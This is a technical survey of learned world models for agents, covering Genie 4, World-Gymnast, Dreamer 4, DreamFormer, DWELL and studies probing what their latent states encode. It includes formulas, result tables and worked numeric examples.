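Google previewed Genie 4 in October 2026. The model's web page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, warns that objects can still change or drift, especially in long sessions or after several complex edits. Accounts differ on how long the model works. During the preview, the page listed "a few minutes" of continuous interaction, and The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reported that a scene stayed consistent for up to two minutes. After the November release to subscribers, Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応*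 (2026) reported about one minute of continuous interaction, citing the official model page. Google's *Genie 4 is now available* recommends the older Genie 3 for longer sessions, which can last up to three minutes. These durations don't measure how long either model can keep track of an object in a closed drawer.

### Rewards from a vision-language model

Genie 3 has no access to the agent's goal, so something else has to determine whether the agent succeeded. When Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested an agent called SIMA in Genie 3's worlds, they gave the goal to SIMA, and Genie 3 generated the results of SIMA's movements.

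*WorldGym* (2025) uses GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, to judge whether the robot completed its task, based on a description of the task and some of the generated frames. This removes the need to train a reward model on demonstrations of each task, although GPT-4o judges only what appears in those frames.

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, used this reward for reinforcement learning. Their group includes Sherry Yang, the first author of the UniSim work. The language instruction goes to the policy and to GPT-4o, while the video model receives only the robot's actions. For each task, the policy produces eight rollouts of up to 40 steps, and GPT-4o gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training compares each reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

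advantage = (r − μ) / σ

The program adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. If two of the eight rollouts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.46. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.6, which makes its actions more likely, and each failure gets about −0.5. The program discards groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, because they offer no comparison.

Sharma and colleagues tested the policies on real robots, so their results are more informative than success rates measured in a simulator. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard errors, from 50 trials per task.

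| Task | Imitation | Imitation plus generated successes | Reinforcement learning in SIMPLER | Reinforcement learning in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10 | 30 ± 10 | 34 ± 7 | 58 ± 4 |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6 | 60 ± 8 | 74 ± 5 | 62 ± 6 |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4 ± 4 | 10 ± 3 | 32 ± 10 | 72 ± 10 |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8 ± 4 | 17 ± 17 | 40 ± 10 | 78 ± 2 |

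The policy trained in SIMPLER, a conventional software simulator, practised on digital copies of the test setups, while the policy trained in the video model did not practise these tasks. The policy trained in the video model still did better on three of the four tasks. The SIMPLER policy also had a different reward, which gave credit for partial progress, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the simulator.

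The large gains over imitation show that a learned video model can be accurate enough to improve a real robot's behaviour. Reinforcement learning seems to matter too, because imitating successful videos from the same model helped much less (second column).

Sharma and colleagues also address UniSim's reliance on existing data. They run the policy on the real robot, train the video model on the new recordings, and then use the improved model to train the policy again. This restores the loop that Dynalang has, but requires more time on the robot.

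### From written prompts to speech

UniSim accepts a new instruction only between segments. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) distinguishes such systems from interactive ones, which accept input while the video is running. Genie 3 can accept text during the video to trigger what Parker-Holder and Fruchter call promptable world events, such as a change in the weather or the arrival of a new character. They note that the agent doesn't necessarily perform these events. As in UniSim, the text changes the world instead of giving the agent evidence about it.

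Genie 4 extends this use of text. In an experiment with robots, the language model Gemini 4 Argon wrote a plan with several steps, and Genie 4 received the steps as captions while generating the video. Unlike UniSim, Genie 4 also produces language, because the sound it generates includes conversations in which characters respond to the user and to each other.

An agent in such a world could hear a character say that the bottle is in the living room. The agent could learn from this remark only if Genie 4 kept its dialogue consistent with its rooms, and Google DeepMind lists the accuracy of sound and the permanence of objects as continuing problems. Written language is even less reliable, because legible text often appears only if the user's description included it.

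Gemini can also comment on the simulation from outside. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash watches the scene, divides a task into steps and checks whether each step has succeeded. Gemini could describe a closed drawer correctly without indicating whether Genie 4 would show an apple inside if the drawer were opened. Dynalang's token decoder, by contrast, works from the world model's own latent state.

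## Which later world models predict language, and which only take it as input?

Dreamer 4, LUMOS, DreamFormer and DWELL learn a world model and train a policy on its predictions, as Dynalang does, but none of them trains the world model to produce words. Where these agents use language at all, it mostly specifies the task for the policy or the reward model. Because these world models have no token decoder, a researcher who wants to know what they represent has to look at decoded images, train a probe or add a text output.

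### Dreamer 4 adds the task last

Dreamer 4 learns Minecraft from recordings of human players and never plays the game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes three phases:

1. **World model.** A tokenizer learns to compress each video frame and restore it, with up to 90% of the image patches hidden. A transformer then learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and the players' actions.
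2. **Task.** The researchers add the current task as an input. The model learns to predict the players' actions and the rewards for that task, and continues to predict video.
3. **Practice.** The policy trains by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, while the transformer stays fixed.

The model has 2 billion parameters, about seven times as many as Dynalang's HomeGrid version, and trains on 2,541 hours of play. The recordings include a log of game events, which the researchers used to define 20 tasks and to mark when a player completed one. These marks provide a reward of 1 or 0.

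The Minecraft agent receives no text. Each task is given as a one-hot vector, so the input doesn't show which tasks are related. The researchers say that text vectors could easily replace the one-hot vectors, and they leave language understanding to future work. Even with text vectors, the text would reach only the parts of the model that choose actions and estimate rewards and values.

In 1,000 test episodes of 60 minutes each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. A policy built on Dreamer 4's world model did better than the Gemma agent even without the practice phase, so a state learned from video alone can be more useful for control than one learned from general training on images and text. The comparison isn't quite even because the world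 model trained on all the recordings, while the Gemma agent trained only on the parts relevant to the tasks.

Dreamer 4 uses a transformer instead of a recurrent memory. The transformer's context covers the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, and its predictions stay consistent for only about that long. Like UniSim, it would probably lose what the agent had learned from an earlier look into the kitchen.

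The only built-in way to inspect the model is to decode its predicted frames. The tokenizer's design allows other types of input, each with its own decoder, so a later version could learn to reconstruct text too.

### Why the task can't change the predicted video

In phase 2, Dreamer 4 receives the task through extra tokens called agent tokens. In a transformer, each token draws information from other tokens through attention, and a mask can stop particular tokens from attending to others. Dreamer 4's mask lets the agent tokens attend to every token, but no other token can attend to them.

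Hansen and Wang (2026) describe their 350-million-parameter reproduction of Dreamer 4 in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. At each time step, the model has one token for the action, one for the noise settings, 32 for the image, four for scratch space and four agent tokens. The agent tokens can attend to all 42 tokens, while the other 38 can attend only to each other. Unlike the original, this version takes language as input. CLIP, a pretrained network, turns each task's written instruction into a vector that goes into the agent tokens.

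The mask stops the image tokens from reading the task, so the same actions lead to the same predicted video for every task. Suppose that, in the recorded data, people who were told to get the bottle nearly always ended up holding it. Without the mask, the model could learn to show a bottle in the agent's hand whenever the task was "get the bottle", whatever the agent did. A policy could then succeed in imagined rollouts by standing still.

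This works for commands but not for hints. "The bottle is in the living room" should change what the model predicts the agent will see there. If the sentence came in through the agent tokens, the policy could use it, but the model would be no more likely to predict a bottle in the living room. To change the prediction, a hint has to enter the model as part of the agent's observations, as it does in Dynalang.

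The mask only controls which tokens can attend to which others when the model makes a prediction, so rewards can still influence the world model during training. The error from a wrong reward prediction travels back through the agent tokens into the parts of the network they attend to. Hansen and Wang allow this, and preventing it would take a stop-gradient.

### When the decoded picture is wrong

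Hansen and Wang built their model to study hallucination, which here means a prediction that looks plausible but doesn't match the real environment. They trained it on 200 simulated control tasks and describe three types of error:

- **Perceptual errors.** The encoder and decoder turn an unfamiliar scene into a familiar one. In an unseen maze, the agent and the goal may be in the right places, but the walls come from a maze in the training data.
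- **Ignored actions.** The predicted video is almost the same whatever the agent does.
- **Diverging scenes.** Something impossible happens during a rollout. For example, the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point.

Perceptual errors matter most to anyone who wants to read a state through its decoder. Reconstruction quality was 38.3 decibels on ten of the training tasks and 17.3 on ten new ones. A drop of 10 decibels means ten times as much squared error, so the error on the new tasks was more than 100 times larger. After further training that included the new tasks, quality on them rose to 38.0. A text decoder might fail similarly by naming a familiar room in place of an unfamiliar one.

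Three signals from the model itself helped predict these errors. The first is how far a predicted state moves after being decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much a prediction shifts as the model removes noise from it. The third is how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. After an adjustment for the amount of motion in the scene, each signal's correlation with the quality of the predicted video had a magnitude of about 0.80.

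For the third signal, a large spread between runs can mean either that the model has seen too little data or that the outcome really is uncertain. In the hallway example, a good model should produce a kitchen with a bottle in one run out of six, so its runs would disagree, but the disagreement would reflect a correct belief rather than a hallucination.

Hansen and Wang found that errors were concentrated in situations the training data rarely covered. Giving each task, rather than each frame, an equal share of the training improved the rollouts. Collecting 50 new episodes per task, chosen by the first signal, raised the average score on the ten new tasks from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. Episodes from expert policies or human players raised it to 0.362. These averages come from only three test episodes per task, so the direction of the gains is more reliable than their size.

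### Instructions for the policy in LUMOS and DreamFormer

LUMOS (2025) and DreamFormer control a simulated robot arm and follow written instructions. *DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes both. LUMOS uses the recurrent world model from DreamerV2. DreamFormer replaces it with a transformer that receives one token per time step and produces a memory h_t, alongside a code z_t of 64 variables with 32 possible values each.

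Both agents learn from CALVIN, a benchmark with about 24 hours of recordings in which people moved a robot arm around a desk without a set goal. The desk has a drawer, a sliding door, lights and three coloured blocks. Only about 1% of the data has written instructions, which people added afterwards to describe what the arm had done.

DreamFormer's world model trains on images and actions, without rewards or text. The researchers then freeze the world model and train a policy and a critic inside it. Both receive the instruction as a vector from a pretrained network.

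The reward measures how closely the policy's imagined states follow the states in a human recording:

r = (s^E · s^π) / max(‖s^E‖, ‖s^π‖)²

Here s^E is the latent state from the recording, s^π is the policy's latent state at the same step, and ‖s‖ is the length of the vector. Suppose s^E is (3, 4), which has length 5. A policy that reaches the same state gets a reward of 25/25 = 1, and one that reaches (4, 3) gets 24/25 = 0.96. A state of (6, 8) points in the same direction but is twice as long, and gets only 50/100 = 0.5. Maximising this reward teaches the policy to imitate the person, and because the policy trains on its own imagined rollouts, it also learns to recover from its own mistakes. When Kotb and colleagues trained the policy to copy recorded actions instead, the average number of instructions completed fell from 2.44 to 1.70.

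The test gives the robot up to five instructions in a row and stops at the first failure. The table shows the average number of instructions completed over 1,000 sequences. HULC copies recorded actions and has no world model. After pretraining on a large collection of videos, GR-1 learns to predict video frames and actions together.

| Agent | One environment | Four environments, tested in one of them | New environment |
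|---|---|---|---|
| LUMOS | 2.34 | – | – |
| DreamFormer | 2.52 | 3.11 | 1.30 |
| HULC | 2.64 | 3.06 | 0.67 |
| GR-1 | – | 4.21 | 3.06 |

DreamFormer most clearly outperforms HULC in the new environment. Its lead over LUMOS is harder to attribute to the transformer. Kotb and colleagues randomly shifted the training images by a few pixels to make the encoder more robust. Without these shifts, DreamFormer completed 2.15 instructions, fewer than LUMOS.

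Both agents learn to match latent states with sentences, but neither can produce a sentence from its latent state. During policy training, an extra loss moves the representation of a series of latent states closer to that of the instruction describing it and further from those of other instructions. A researcher could use this to rank candidate sentences by how well they match a given series. The ranking would probably work best for sentences like those in training, which describe what the arm did, and might not work for sentences about the contents of a closed drawer.

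DreamFormer's image decoder also shows less of the latent state than Dynalang's. It receives only z_t, which the encoder computes from the current image alone. Any memory of objects out of view has to be in h_t, which the decoder never receives.

### Does predicting reward narrow the state?

Kotb and colleagues deliberately left rewards out of the world model. They argue that a model trained to predict the reward for one task learns a state suited to that task, which makes it less useful for others.

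This would be a serious problem if reward were the only training signal. An agent rewarded only for bottles could lose all information about plates without making its reward predictions worse. Dynalang's image and token losses counteract this because they also cover objects that bring no reward. The state seems most likely to lose information about those objects when the reward loss is large compared with the other losses, or when the state is too small to hold everything.

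Kotb and colleagues did not test a version of DreamFormer that predicts rewards. Their comparison with HULC can't settle the question either, because HULC has no world model.

Hansen and Wang test this more directly. They trained two copies of one pretrained world model for another 30,000 steps, one with reward prediction and one without. The table shows averages over the 200 training tasks, measured on recordings held out from training.

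| Measure | Without reward | With reward |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement over repeating the last frame (decibels) | 3.01 | 3.14 |
| Error with shuffled actions, relative to error with the right ones | 1.67 | 1.62 |
| Change after decoding and encoding again (lower is better) | 1.306 | 1.318 |

The researchers found no significant difference, which is evidence against a large effect. However, their model had already finished its main training, and it learned rewards for 200 tasks at once, so no single task could dominate. The measures also cover the whole image, so a state could stop representing one small bottle with little effect on any of them.

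In DreamerV3's stop-gradient experiments, performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signals, which also suggests that reward is not the main source of the useful information in the state.

Leaving out reward has a drawback too, because the model then has no signal for which details matter for a task. DreamFormer's imitation reward compares entire latent states, so if the state records the position of a block unrelated to the instruction, a difference in that position also lowers the reward.

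Kotb and colleagues' second argument, about data, has better support. An agent that collects its own experience mostly sees the situations its current policy leads to, and Hansen and Wang found that errors were concentrated in poorly covered situations. The argument applies to Dynalang, which learns from its own play.

### A latent world inside a vision-language model

In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) built DWELL on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that could already generate text. They kept the original weights fixed and added two small sets of weights that turn the same network into a world model and a policy.

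The latent state consists of 36 vectors with 2,048 numbers each. As in an RSSM, there are two ways to update it:

- Posterior: z_t = Σ(z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, ν(o_t))
- Prior: ẑ_t = Ψ(z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Here ν(o_t) stands for the visual tokens from the current image. The state feeds back into the next update, so the model is recurrent even though it is built from a transformer.

Four losses train the world model. The first matches the prior to the posterior, and the second matches the posterior to features from V-JEPA2, a separate, frozen visual encoder. The third trains the reward model on real episodes, and the reward model then supplies rewards for imagined ones. The fourth is a regulariser that prevents all states from becoming the same. No loss requires the model to reconstruct images or produce text, although three of the five test environments include written instructions.

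DWELL computes its prior deterministically, whereas Dynalang samples its prior at random. Suppose one number in the state is 1 when the kitchen contains a bottle and 0 when it doesn't. If the chance of a bottle is one in six, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is about 0.17. This equals the probability of a bottle, but the predicted state matches neither kind of kitchen. The policy might treat it as uncertainty about the bottle or as an indistinct bottle. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can't distinguish a confident prediction from an ambiguous one.

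DWELL solved 53% of the puzzles in Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and reached the goal in 51% of games of FrozenLake, where the agent has to avoid holes in the ice. An adapted version of LeWorldModel, another agent that predicts latent states, scored 44% and 29%. But in first-person navigation, DWELL scored 39%, compared with 73% for GRPO, a method without a world model. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent can often tell what to do there from its current view, so predicting further ahead adds little.

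DWELL's reported overall score is 0.38, the highest of the trained agents. This average seems to include an error, because the four robot manipulation scores average 0.21 but the table lists 0.28. The corrected overall score would be about 0.36, still ahead of GRPO's 0.28.

The policy takes the world model's state directly as input. When the researchers gave the policy its own representation and added a network to translate between the two, success fell from 53% to 38% in Sokoban and from 51% to 42% in FrozenLake. Sharing the state also makes inspection easier, because a probe would read the same numbers that the policy receives.

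The network has been trained to predict this state and act on it, but not to put it into words. If someone passed the 36 vectors to the language model and asked where the bottle was, the model might produce a fluent answer based on its training data about kitchens in general rather than on the vectors.

The table compares the designs.

| Agent | Where language enters | Does the world model have a text loss? | Source of reward | Ways to read the state |
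|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynalang | World model | Yes | Environment | Decoded text and images |
| Dreamer 4 | Nowhere in the Minecraft tests | No | Events in the recordings | Decoded images |
| Dreamer 4 reproduction | Policy and reward model | No | Recorded rewards | Decoded images |
| LUMOS and DreamFormer | Policy and critic | No | Similarity to human recordings | Decoded images, and matching with candidate sentences |
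| DWELL | Instructions in three of five environments | No | Environment | Probes; the language model has no training in describing the state |

### Words, frames and actions in one sequence

GR-1, the highest-scoring agent in the CALVIN comparison, uses one transformer to predict both video frames and actions. Li and colleagues describe a wider group of models that jointly predict observations and actions, including WorldVLA (2025). Such a model could also predict text tokens in the same sequence, but if it reads an instruction and outputs only frames and actions, it has no text loss.

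With Dynalang, a researcher can estimate the odds of each next word only by drawing many samples. Adding a transformer trained on the words themselves would fix this, because it would give every possible next word a probability that the researcher could read directly.

Some agents already combine a text loss with visual prediction. CoT-WAM learns to generate subtask descriptions and goal images, and DLLM predicts a sentence vector for each change in its game. Their text covers what to do next or what has just changed, so it would not teach a model to describe where an unseen bottle is. For that, the training data needs sentences about things outside the agent's view, like the hints in HomeGrid, and enough experience for the model to learn when those sentences are true.

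## What do the latent states encode?

Researchers have recovered the shapes, colours and positions of objects from the latent states of agents that learned to predict images. The results depend heavily on how each agent was trained, because training encourages a network to store a fact only if doing so lowers one of its losses. Most of the evidence comes from agents that take in no text. For Dynalang, Lin and colleagues provide illustrations but few measurements.

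### What the losses ask for

Dynalang's losses train the state to keep the current image and word, whatever determines the reward, and whatever helps predict the next code. Because the gradient flows back through the memory, the losses can also train the state to keep a fact that will matter only 50 steps later.

The state may drop information that does not help lower any of these losses. Suppose the agent passes a clock, and nothing it later sees, reads or receives as reward depends on the time shown. The image loss trains the model to encode the clock face while it is in view, but no loss trains it to remember the time afterwards. The network may remember it anyway. The regulariser discourages information from entering the code, but no loss penalises keeping it in memory.

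The latent state can also lose useful information. Suppose a bottle is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and nothing else about the next step is uncertain. If the latent state no longer encodes which room the bottle was in, the divergence when the agent opens a door is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. This is below the floor of 1 nat, so the prediction loss doesn't train the model to keep this information, though it would in a busier scene where other uncertainty pushed the total divergence above the floor.

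### Sufficient for what?

A state is sufficient for a purpose if the agent could throw away its whole history, keep only the state, and lose nothing that matters for that purpose. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, uses this idea to sort world models by what their states are for. Three purposes matter here:

- **Prediction.** The state supports the same forecasts of future observations as the full history would.
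- **Control.** The state preserves every difference that affects how much reward the agent can still earn. In symbols, V\*(history) ≈ V\*(z) and Q\*(history, a) ≈ Q\*(z, a). V\* is the highest expected total of future rewards, and Q\* is the same total if the agent takes action a first.
- **Reconstruction.** The state contains enough to redraw the observation. Kim gives no formal definition for this purpose and treats it as one end of a spectrum, with states that keep only what a task needs towards the other end.

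A state can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. In the hallway, a state that stores only the picture of the wall is enough to reconstruct the current image, but it does not help predict what is behind the doors. A state that records where every object is, but not the instruction, can be used to predict all the images but not which object will earn a reward. A state that stores only the value of each possible action is enough to choose the next action, but no decoder could reconstruct an image of the kitchen from it.

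Kim restates the standard result that an exact belief state is sufficient for both prediction and control, provided the agent also knows how the environment works. A state that is sufficient for prediction may still not be sufficient for control, as the missing instruction shows. Predicting text partly solves this problem in HomeGrid, because the instruction is repeated and a model has to remember it to predict the upcoming tokens well.

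Kim also points out that a model can learn which events usually follow others without learning what an action causes. If a trained HomeGrid agent always presses the pedal when a hint tells it to, its recent experience contains almost no cases of grasping a pedal bin, and its state may not encode what grasping one would do. Dynalang has some protection because it chose its own actions during training, including many bad ones early on.

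Kim concludes that a state is better when it fits its task, even if it holds less information. Reconstruction can waste capacity on details that don't affect any action. But if an agent will face new tasks, we can't predict which details it will need.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* tests how useful such extra information can be. Its agents explored without a task, and task rewards could not change the world model. New policies then learned specific tasks inside that model without having practiced them in the environment. On physical-control tasks where the agents received joint measurements, many of the exploration methods led to policies that performed as well as agents trained on the task reward. In Craftax, a survival game where the agents received images, the best policy reached 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task reward. A latent state can therefore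 contain much of the information a task requires before the model has learned from that task's rewards.

The same experiments compared DreamerV3, which reconstructs observations, with two variants that match internal representations instead. DreamerV3 generally did better, which supports keeping the reconstruction losses. But the variants also had different auxiliary networks and loss weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction.

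### Asking a frozen state questions in English

Scores on later tasks show whether a state is useful, but not which facts it contains. *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale et al., 2020) investigates this by training agents to explore a 3D room and then decoding answers to questions such as "What shape is the red object?" from their memories.

The room was L-shaped and held a random selection of objects, drawn from 50 shapes and 10 colours. The agent received a small first-person image at each step and earned 1 point for each object it visited. Once it had visited them all, it could earn the points again. Each episode lasted 900 steps. The agent's memory was an LSTM with two layers of 256 units.

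Das and colleagues compared three agents:

- **A plain LSTM agent** learned only from the exploration reward.
- **CPC|A** also learned by contrastive prediction. It ran its memory forward through the actions the agent would take and had to tell the real future image from images taken at random from other episodes. The comparison used the encoder's summary of each image.
- **SimCore** ran its memory forward in the same way, but had to generate the future image itself, up to 16 steps ahead.

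The probe was a separate LSTM that started from the agent's memory, received the question, and ran for 12 steps before choosing a one-word answer. A stop-gradient kept the probe's errors from changing the agent. Das and colleagues scored the answer at the end of the episode, when the object in question was often out of view, so the probe could answer only if the memory had kept the information.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The first column of results is for a control whose images were all blank. The last is for an agent trained without the stop-gradient, so the questions shaped its memory.

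| Question | Blank images | Plain LSTM | CPC\|A | SimCore | Trained through the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine types | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |
| Shape of an object, given its colour | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| Colour of an object, given its shape | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there an object of this shape? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many objects have this shape? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
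| How many objects have this colour? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| Shape of an object near another | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| Colour of an object near another | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |

The blank-image control shows how well a probe can score by learning which answers are common. It scored 49% and 70% on two types of yes-or-no question that compare numbers of objects. SimCore scored 56% and 73%, so these questions provide little evidence that its memory compares quantities. SimCore's overall score of 60% is best judged against the control's 29%. The results for shape and colour are much stronger evidence, because guessing rarely gives the right answer to those questions.

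The agent trained through the questions scored 96% on shape, so the images contained the answer and an agent could learn to keep it. The plain LSTM agent also visited the objects, but the exploration reward did not require it to remember their shapes, which helps explain its failure. Das and colleagues treat the agent trained through the questions as an upper bound, but SimCore beat it on questions about whether a shape was present. They suggest that learning to answer many types of question while exploring may have involved trade-offs.

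A weak probe can miss information, so Das and colleagues varied the number of steps the probe ran before answering. With SimCore, accuracy rose as the number of steps increased from 1 to 12, then fell. With the plain LSTM, no setting did better than chance. A weak probe therefore probably doesn't explain the difference between the agents, although a different type of probe might still find information in the LSTM's states.

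A powerful probe raises the opposite worry, because it could memorise pairs of questions and answers. Das and colleagues therefore held back some combinations of colour and shape from the probe's training. The probe might train on blue cars and green tables, for example, and then have to identify a blue table. With SimCore's memory, it scored well above chance on the held-out combinations, though somewhat lower than on those it had trained on. This suggests that the probe could read colour and shape separately. The result is weaker evidence of how the agent would handle an unfamiliar object, because only the probe's training left out these combinations.

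The ranking also held in a second environment with a rectangular room and fewer object types. SimCore again gave the best answers about colour, and the other two agents did worse, with similar results.

### Why contrastive prediction did so poorly

CPC|A also predicts the future, but its memory was hardly better than the plain LSTM's for answering questions. One likely reason is that its task was easier. SimCore has to represent that the object in the corner is a green chair to generate a future image, while CPC|A may need only a few distinctive features to tell the real image from images of other rooms. Taking the wrong images from the same episode removes some of these shortcuts, but it did not help CPC|A answer the questions.

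CPC|A's memory still held some information about the room's layout, even though the question probe could not answer from it. When Das and colleagues trained a network to redraw the room from above, it made smaller errors with CPC|A's memory than with the plain LSTM's. A failed probe does not rule out that the memory holds other information, or that a different probe could find the same fact.

Earlier work drew maps from an agent's memory. Gregor and colleagues introduced SimCore in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (2019). According to Das and colleagues, Gregor's group found that the choice of predictive model strongly affects how well a probe can recover the agent's position and a map of its surroundings. Each of those properties needed its own probe, whereas the question probe can cover many properties with one network.

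Dynalang and SimCore both have to produce images, but SimCore learns to generate them several steps ahead, while Dynalang reconstructs the current image and predicts the next code. SimCore's 72% on shape therefore makes it plausible that Dynalang's memory also holds facts about objects out of view, but it doesn't indicate how many.

### Are the predicted states right?

A world model also has to predict how its state will change, which the question probe didn't test. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) measured what the latent states of DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM contain and how accurate their predicted states are. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards and predicted latent states without reconstructing images. LeWM learns only to predict latent states and then searches for good actions.

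Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. The first is

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).

The true state of the environment is s, and r(s) is the model's latent state for it. The function f gives the real effect of action a, and f̂ is the model's prediction of that effect. The first condition is that predicting from the current latent state gives the same result as carrying out the action and encoding the resulting state. The second condition is that two different true states never get the same latent state.

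This standard is stricter than Kim's. A model that ignores an irrelevant clock could have a state that is sufficient for its task and still fail the second condition, which would make it unfaithful.

To test the first condition, the researchers ran each model forward without new observations and compared its predicted states with the states it computed from the real observations. Their score, latent rollout consistency, is

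1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

Suppose one entry of the latent state ends at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four episodes, and the model predicts 1, 2, 3 and 3. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 5, so the score is 1 − 1/5 = 80%. Always predicting the mean would score 0%.

The three test environments were very simple: a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a two-jointed arm. Five numbers fully describe the situation in the cart task, CartPole. The researchers trained four copies of each model on these numbers and four on images. They also trained probes to recover the positions and velocities. They report each probe's error as a percentage of a control's error, where the control was trained on shuffled answers. The table shows the CartPole results.

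| Model | Consistency after 10 steps, from numbers | From images | Velocity error, from numbers | From images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 63.8 | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 29.6 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| LeWM | 100.0 | 96.7 | 0.7 | 10.2 |

Across the three environments, probes mostly recovered positions with errors of 0–7%, whichever input the model received. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22% and were much larger for the models trained on images. This makes sense because a single image shows the pole's position but not its velocity, so the model has to combine several images to estimate velocity.

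DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from images even when their predicted states were poor. LeWM could not, because it chooses actions by searching through its predictions. Its CartPole reward fell from 757 with numeric inputs to 151 with image inputs, although its consistency after 10 steps was still 96.7%. Swinging the pole upright takes more than 10 steps, so small errors had more time to build up.

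Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then gave the image models the true velocities along with each image. TD-MPC2's consistency rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, and its velocity error fell to 1.9%. DreamerV3's velocity error fell only to 8.1%, so its state contained little more information about velocity than before. The researchers suggest the cause is a mismatch between the posterior, which had access to the velocities, and the prior, which did not. Another possible reason is that velocities were of little help to the image decoder, since a picture of the pole looks the same at any speed.

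A further experiment tested whether a model can fail because information is hard to extract rather than missing. The researchers scrambled CartPole's five numbers with up to three layers of a fixed, reversible function before giving them to LeWM. The scrambling preserved all the information, but LeWM solved the task only with zero or one layer. A model can therefore receive all the information it needs and still fail to form a useful state.

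These results are strong evidence that a high reward does not guarantee accurate predictions. But they may exaggerate how bad the predictions are in normal use, because the test data came mostly from random movements. LeWM had trained on similar movements, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had learned from their own behaviour.

The consistency score is also a poor measure of belief when the outcome is uncertain. For DreamerV3, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider averaged 500 sampled predictions and compared the average with what happened. Suppose one kitchen in six contains a bottle, and the model correctly gives each kitchen a 1/6 probability of containing one. The model would score 0 on an entry that is 1 when there is a bottle and 0 when there isn't, the same as a model that had learned only the average. All three test environments were deterministic, and they leave open how their findings extend to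 environments with chance or hidden facts.

### The ball that disappears

In Atari Pong, mistakes about one small object can decide the game. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3 and four other world-model agents, froze the world models, and let an outside policy play inside them. All five models made obvious mistakes, such as the ball disappearing in one DreamerV3 rollout.

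Lu and colleagues also trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the agent's own training method, then tested it in the real game. Scores range from −21 to 21.

| World model | Original agent | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The problem behind the DreamerV3 result must be in the imagined states or in the rewards predicted from them. A decoder that fails to draw the ball can't explain the result, because DreamerV3's policy never uses the decoded images.

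The original agents probably did much better because they had learned together with their world models, and new experience from the game could correct model errors that the policy exploited. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model needs to be accurate only for behavior close to the current policy's. The original policies support this, since they produced visually consistent rollouts in their own models. The researchers also stopped updating the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. This hurt DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, affected TWISTER less, and did not hurt Simulus.

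A probe of the agent's latent states might be accurate on states from normal play but fail when the agent does something unusual, so it matters where the states come from.

The gap extended beyond Pong, with the new DreamerV3 policies doing worse than the original agents in 23 of 26 Atari games. However, each agent had only one training run, with 100,000 steps of experience. Dynalang had 50 million steps in HomeGrid, which may have given it a more reliable model.

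Lu and colleagues suspected that the ball had too little influence on the image loss, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose the ball covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 colour image, and leaving it out causes an error of 0.5 in each of their three colour values. This adds 4 × 3 × 0.5² = 3 to the image loss. An error of 0.03 across the whole image, as in the earlier example, adds about 11. The model can therefore reduce the loss more by slightly improving the background than by drawing the ball.

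They therefore added a loss that averages the squared error over the ball's pixels alone, so it doesn't depend on the ball's size. In DreamerV3, they multiplied this average by the number of values in the image and by a weight of 0.1. With the numbers above, a missing ball would add another 0.1 × 12,288 × 0.25, or about 307, to the loss.

Lu and colleagues trained each world model on the same recordings with and without the extra loss, then trained new policies on the images each model generated. With the extra loss, the average Pong score rose from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3's model and from −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND's. Scores for TWISTER and Simulus also rose, by about 12 points each, while STORM's stayed at −21. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same scores to choose the weight of the extra loss. Still, the improvements in four of the five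 models support the idea that a loss on a small object helps a model represent it.

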